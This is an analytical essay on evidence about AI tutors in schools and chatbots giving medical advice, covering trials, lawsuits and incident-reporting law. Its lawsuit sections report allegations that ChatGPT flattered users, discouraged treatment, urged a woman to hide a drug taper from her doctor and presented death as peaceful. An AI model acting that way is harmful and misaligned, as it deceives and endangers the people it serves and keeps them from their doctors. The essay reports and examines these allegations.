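| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | GPT Base, a plain chatbot | In four class sessions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | GPT Tutor, which gives hints | In four class sessions | Exam scores unchanged |
| *Teaching with Gemini*, Sierra Leone | Gemini in lessons led by teachers | 69% reached 12 hours | Test scores up 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo | Typical student messaged it on a third of practice days | Test scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
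| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Course assistant, mostly set to give answers | About 15% ever used it | Grades down 0.37 SD in matched courses |

Another university trial had the opposite result when instructors designed the AI tools themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared changes in results from earlier years in classes with and without these tools. Most students took supervised paper exams, where they could not use AI. Learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59). Instructors who build a tool for a course probably also find a use for it there, whereas most of the Maryland instructors left a standard assistant on its original settings.

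Judging by these trials, adoption is a more useful measure than approval for schools worried about shadow use. A student who never opens the school's tutor will ask ChatGPT or work alone, as before. The tutor has to be useful when the student would otherwise reach for a phone, and one that refuses to give the answer is at a disadvantage. None of these trials measured whether students used general chatbots less once they had a tutor.

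### Learning that depends on unaided work

In medicine and law, a better general chatbot usually makes shadow use safer. In school it may make shadow use more harmful, because students have less reason to try when a chatbot solves every problem correctly. The harm formula still applies, but hG has to measure what students fail to learn, which can increase as the chatbot makes fewer errors. This loss of learning is the strongest reason to restrict AI in schools, and it also applies to approved tools if students can use them to avoid the work.

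New York's officials rely on this reason. Mamdani says that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Evidence from older students gives the argument some support. The Turkish students with GPT Base did better in practice but learned less, and the Nottingham students attempted fewer questions when they had ChatGPT. FutureEd cites a June 2026 paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of the growing evidence that students let AI do the thinking, a habit it calls "cognitive surrender".

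Students may also lose little if schools turn off the AI in practice software. In Tennessee, Khan Academy's exercises with the tutor produced about the gains that researchers expected without the tutor. New York can keep many of the 38 products and disable only their generative features. The city's recommended limit of 45 minutes of individual screen time a day for grades 6 to 8 would also leave room for the Tennessee students' practice, which was at most about 45 minutes a week.

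The Sierra Leone trial is the main evidence on the other side. Its students were in grades 7 and 8, which New York's moratorium covers, so a New York maths teacher could not repeat those lessons this year. Even if she could, it is doubtful that her students would gain as much, because qualified teachers are scarce in much of Sierra Leone and Gemini may have supplied explanations that a New York class already gets. Stronger students in the trial also gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for a student who started 1 SD above average and only about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below.

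Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that the moratorium will hurt poor children because richer parents will make sure theirs learn to use AI. He is probably right that richer children will have more access, but it is less clear that this will help them learn maths or writing, since they are also the most free to let ChatGPT do their homework. In Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to college, so handing out a chatbot may not narrow the gap either.

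The moratorium should limit young children's access to chatbots more than teenagers'. A six-year-old seldom has her own phone and can't easily type a question, so a classroom ban removes most of her access. These trials tested older students, so the city has little evidence of benefit for a child that young. A 13-year-old with a phone loses a supervised tool at school but can still use an unsupervised one at home. Having her do writing and problem sets in class, with her phone put away, restricts her use more reliably, but it takes time from teaching. A class that spends one of its five weekly English lessons on essays students used to write at home gives up a fifth of its lessons.

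## Reported harms and what incident records leave out

A school can find out whether a chatbot has harmed learning by giving students an exam without it. Harm from bad medical advice is harder to detect, because it usually becomes public only if a doctor publishes the case or the patient or a relative sues. The five cases below became known in these ways or through a state lawsuit that relied on earlier suits. None shows any sign that the person had lost access to an approved tool.

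### A man who replaced salt with bromide

In August 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues at the University of Washington published a case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* about a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became paranoid, hallucinated and tried to leave, and doctors held him involuntarily. He had been using sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months, and his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

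The poisoning is established, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's account. He said he wanted to remove chloride from his diet and had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. The doctors never saw that conversation. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, without a specific health warning or a question about why they wanted to know. Bromide does replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the original reply may have been correct for a use other than diet.

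No restriction had kept the man from using a better tool. An approved tool for planning kidney patients' diets, for example, would probably not have discussed chemical substitutes. But he had studied nutrition at college and designed the experiment himself, so he might have made the same mistake with a search engine.

On admission the man said he took no supplements, and he didn't explain the bromide until he began to improve. His doctors could publish the case because bromide poisoning is now very rare. If ChatGPT had instead told him to take too much ibuprofen and he had developed a bleeding ulcer, he would have looked like any other patient with that condition.

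### Winters v. OpenAI

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, almost killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. The fullest account, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), gives only his side because Tech Justice Law is one of the organisations representing him.

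Winters began using GPT-4o in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. At first it advised him to consult a professional about his health, but his lawyers say it did so less often as he used it more. After he had dizzy spells in June 2025, ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. He told it that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, hours before he called an ambulance, it allegedly reassured him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous.

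According to the complaint, hospital doctors found massive clots in both lungs and attributed them to lack of movement. One wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia". If the complaint quotes the notes accurately, he did have an embolism and the chatbot's diagnosis was probably wrong.

The cause is less clear, because the doctors also thought that smaller clots might have produced his earlier symptoms. If so, the clots may have been forming before ChatGPT recommended the recliner, and its advice could have made them worse but not started them. The more serious failure would then be that it kept him from a scan that might have found them. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably point out that paramedics examined him on 8 June and judged him stable.

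Winters had seen several doctors since 2022 but felt they had dismissed his symptoms, and his wife is a registered nurse. He moved from web searches to ChatGPT because he was frustrated with doctors and curious about the technology, so this was parallel use. An approved symptom checker might have asked set questions about breathlessness and sent him to hospital, and it probably wouldn't have kept him talking for weeks in the language of his faith. But the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health found that a product made for medical use can still triage badly.

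### Wan v. OpenAI

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent epileptic seizures. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug's effect on her speech would hurt her in interviews. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), her parents allege that on 16 January GPT-4o began a plan to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days. They sued on 27 October.

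She had seizures as the dose fell, and ChatGPT allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that chat logs show she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times and that ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. Before an appointment on 29 January, it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor. When she declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, it allegedly praised her.

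Wan died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). According to the complaint, a test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range. No court has decided whether the taper contributed to her death.

Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) also happens to people who keep taking their medicine. It kills about one in a thousand adults with epilepsy each year, or roughly 3,000 Americans. If 29% of them used chatbots for health each month, the rate KFF found, about 870 would have been users even if chatbots had never harmed anyone. A death soon after using ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. Wan's parents have much more evidence, because the logs and the blood test connect the advice to a low drug level,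 which raises the risk of seizures.

Under the FDA's label, doctors should withdraw lamotrigine in stages over at least two weeks unless safety requires a faster withdrawal. Wan's planned taper was initially longer than that, so its length was not obviously the problem, although the suit alleges that ChatGPT later sped it up. That guidance is meant for withdrawal supervised by a doctor, and Wan's doctor allegedly did not know about the taper.

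There was no approved chatbot for managing epilepsy drugs, so Wan could not have lost access to one. An epilepsy tool with limits like those on UpDoc's diabetes app or Doctronic's renewals in Utah would not have written her schedule. She could then have returned to ChatGPT, which was already giving her what she asked for. She also had a doctor, and had an appointment with one two weeks before she died.

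OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after the date given for her death. The company gave a similar answer to a family who sued in May over a student's fatal overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The answer is fair but incomplete. Lawsuits take months to prepare, so the model involved will often be unavailable by the time a death becomes public, and nobody outside the company can test whether its successor would have done the same.

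### Austin Gordon

Austin Gordon, a man of about 40, died by suicide in late 2025. His mother alleges that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024, while struggling with the end of a long relationship, and that he and the chatbot used nicknames and exchanged declarations of love. He was in therapy and taking medication when the conversations deteriorated, according to Courthouse News. She alleges that ChatGPT presented death as peaceful and continued after he said he did not want to die. OpenAI replied that it had kept improving ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments with help from mental health clinicians, CBS News reported.

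The death is established, and the logs can show what ChatGPT wrote. It is much harder to know whether he would have lived without those conversations, because he was already unwell enough to be in treatment.

Gordon's attachment to ChatGPT began while Woebot was still running, so Woebot's closure could not have caused it. The self-harm filter in Woebot's generative version would probably have prevented the alleged exchange. But Gordon seems to have valued ChatGPT as a romantic companion, which no therapy app would have offered him.

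The parents of a teenager named Adam Raine filed an earlier suit against OpenAI in August 2025. The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged in the post that safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which fits the claim by Winters's lawyers that warnings faded over months of use.

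### Iowa and the other states

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird announced a suit against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alongside her counterparts from Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana are also suing, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Florida had filed the first such suit by a state, according to its attorney general's office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

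Iowa alleges that OpenAI broke the state's consumer fraud law by failing to warn people properly about ChatGPT or restrict its use, especially by minors. The state's petition refers to false medical advice and to responses that encouraged violence or self-harm. It also cites suits by families, including one over a teenager's death from a combination of drugs. Those families' cases therefore appear in the public record at least twice, so counting lawsuits would overestimate the number of people harmed.

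A consumer fraud case mainly concerns what OpenAI told the public, so Iowa may not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A win would establish that the company misled people but would provide little evidence of how often its advice hurts them. The state could still learn a lot if the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal records of complaints and dangerous conversations.

### Who has to report harm

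In the United States, the maker of an approved medical device must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they recurred. The EU allows 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for a death. The FDA publishes many of the reports it receives in a searchable database, so researchers can look for patterns that no single hospital would notice.

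OpenAI does not have to report harms linked to ordinary ChatGPT as long as regulators do not treat it as a medical device. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but the hospital that treated Winters did not have to report his case. His occupational therapists recorded that he had received "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT", but the public learned about it a year later, when he sued.

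Some newer laws do reach general chatbots or the models behind them:

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Would it cover a death after bad medical advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | The model's maker | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Probably |
| California's frontier AI law, from January 2026 | Makers of the most heavily trained models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Almost certainly not |
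| California's companion chatbot law, reports from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | How often they referred users to crisis services each year | No, it counts referrals |

The most important duty is the EU's, which has applied since August 2025. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing it with fines. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads even indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, which seems to describe what Wan's parents allege. But the Act does not require the Commission's AI Office, which receives the reports, to publish them, and it is unclear whether a company would have to report a death in Seattle.

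American proposals have focused on liability. A draft bill that Utah published in November would require doctors or clinics to tell patients when they use certain AI systems, and would settle whether developers, doctors or healthcare organisations are liable for errors, according to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026). The bill would help injured patients who already know what went wrong.

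Device reporting also misses some harms because a maker can report only what it learns. If someone dies at home after using an approved therapy chatbot, the family may never contact the company. Wellness apps such as Ash and Earkick are usually outside device reporting, as is ChatGPT, so the Illinois ban did not move their users from a monitored product to an unmonitored one.

People who report harm to a chatbot's maker may get no response. Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm, alleges that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026). If that is true, even the company's own records may understate the harm.

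Company statistics cover far more people than lawsuits do, but they usually omit what happened to those people. OpenAI's figure of more than a million users a week expressing suicidal thoughts is based on their conversations. It doesn't include how many of them got help, and the number who attempted suicide is unknown.

The number of lawsuits also can't be turned into a harm rate. For example, if ChatGPT seriously harmed one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week, that would be 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year. A few dozen known cases would be consistent with that rate, and also with one a hundred times lower. Both would be very far from the rates in the first section's worked example, which cover a whole period of use.

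### Patients who don't tell their doctors

Some harm never enters any record because patients hide their chatbot use. Zocdoc, an American company that books medical appointments, reported from a patient survey that some hide it from their doctors. The company earns money when people see doctors, so it has a reason to emphasise the risks of not seeing one, but the behaviour is easy to believe. The bromide patient did not at first mention his experiment, and Wan allegedly followed ChatGPT's advice to conceal hers.

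Doctors can't correct advice they don't know about. Wan's appointment gave her neurologist one chance to stop the taper, and the neurologist would almost certainly have objected if she had mentioned it. Otherwise, the neurologist could only have wondered why she refused a blood test.

Hidden use also distorts comparisons between tools. A prescribed app appears in a patient's notes, so doctors will tend to connect a bad outcome with it, but they will not suspect ChatGPT unless the patient mentions it. Hospitals could reduce this bias by asking patients on admission whether they have taken advice from a chatbot, as they already do about supplements. Patients would be more likely to answer honestly if the question were routine.

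### Trials with the public

Controlled trials avoid many of these gaps because researchers record every participant's result, including the uneventful ones. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use.

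When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right action in about 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation. People often left out important symptoms, and when the chatbot did mention a relevant condition, many did not include it in their final answer. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words and received opposite advice. Such errors could not occur with Mount Sinai's written cases.

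Participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or ask more questions. The control group mostly resembles people who get no professional help and look things up themselves. If chatbot users decide what to do about as well as the control group, hG is close to hN in the harm formula, and a restriction that moves people from no help to a general chatbot would have little effect on harm. This applies only to 2024 models and single decisions about urgency. Months of conversation like Winters's could be far more dangerous.

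In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot built on a language model before their doctor's appointment. The experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits over a month in 2025. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and these users were more often young, male, employed or visiting for the first time.

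The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a drug it recommended than over an unnecessary test.

Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. The share who got a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. These averages include the 83% who ignored the offer. If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, their chance of a prescription fell by about 27 points (4.6 divided by 0.17), a large effect for one conversation.

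Chen and colleagues found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this could be chance, and the measure would miss anyone who went to another hospital. These patients were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though doctors found that they described their symptoms more clearly. They received fewer antibiotics, which may be an improvement where doctors overprescribe them, but the study can't show whether the antibiotics they didn't get were unnecessary.

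The chatbot in the Chinese trial was cautious, but in the lawsuits ChatGPT allegedly encouraged one patient to stop a drug and gave another detailed plans for taking several. The difference may lie in how long people used it. Patients in the trial asked about a coming appointment, while Winters and Wan returned repeatedly to a chatbot whose replies already supported their plans. Their cases are also extremes among hundreds of millions of users, and a month at one hospital would be unlikely to include any like them.

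### Whether newer models do better

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in *Curbside Chatbots*. In a November audit, they gave 41 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot the same 19 mental health cases, including depression, schizophrenia, anorexia and ordinary grief. They wrote three versions of each case, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the person affected. Each version ended with a general request for recommendations or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. With three repeats, they collected 35,055 answers. They also had 29 of the models rate long lists of possible treatments for the same cases.

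The models mostly recommended treatments they rated well. Many gave clinicians a consultation-style answer and gave relatives and patients a simpler, more hedged one. When asked about a particular kind of treatment, models more often suggested options they had rated below zero as a first choice, usually with conditions attached. A patient who asks "are there any meds you would recommend?" may therefore get a worse suggestion than one who asks what to do, even though the models could have answered no.

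The audit compared models from different generations, but it can't show whether the newer ones are safer. Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers because experts often disagree about treatment, so their results describe the advice without scoring it. Each test also sent the underlying model only a single message, without the memory or the long history that Winters's lawyers blame.

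Other evidence, including the breathing test and OpenAI's evaluations described earlier, suggests that newer models recognise urgent cases better. But the models in Bean and colleagues' trial could already identify the relevant condition in nearly every case, so greater medical knowledge alone would not have prevented most of the failures. A newer chatbot would have to elicit the symptoms a worried person leaves out and make its main advice hard to overlook. Some now ask more questions before answering, which could help.

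No one appears to have repeated the British trial with the models in use in December 2026. A new version could keep the same scenarios and add an arm with a regulator-approved chatbot. A specialised product would not necessarily perform better. Tanatarova reports that a Northwestern Medicine study tested ten AI apps that assess photographs for skin cancer, and none met the accuracy benchmarks.
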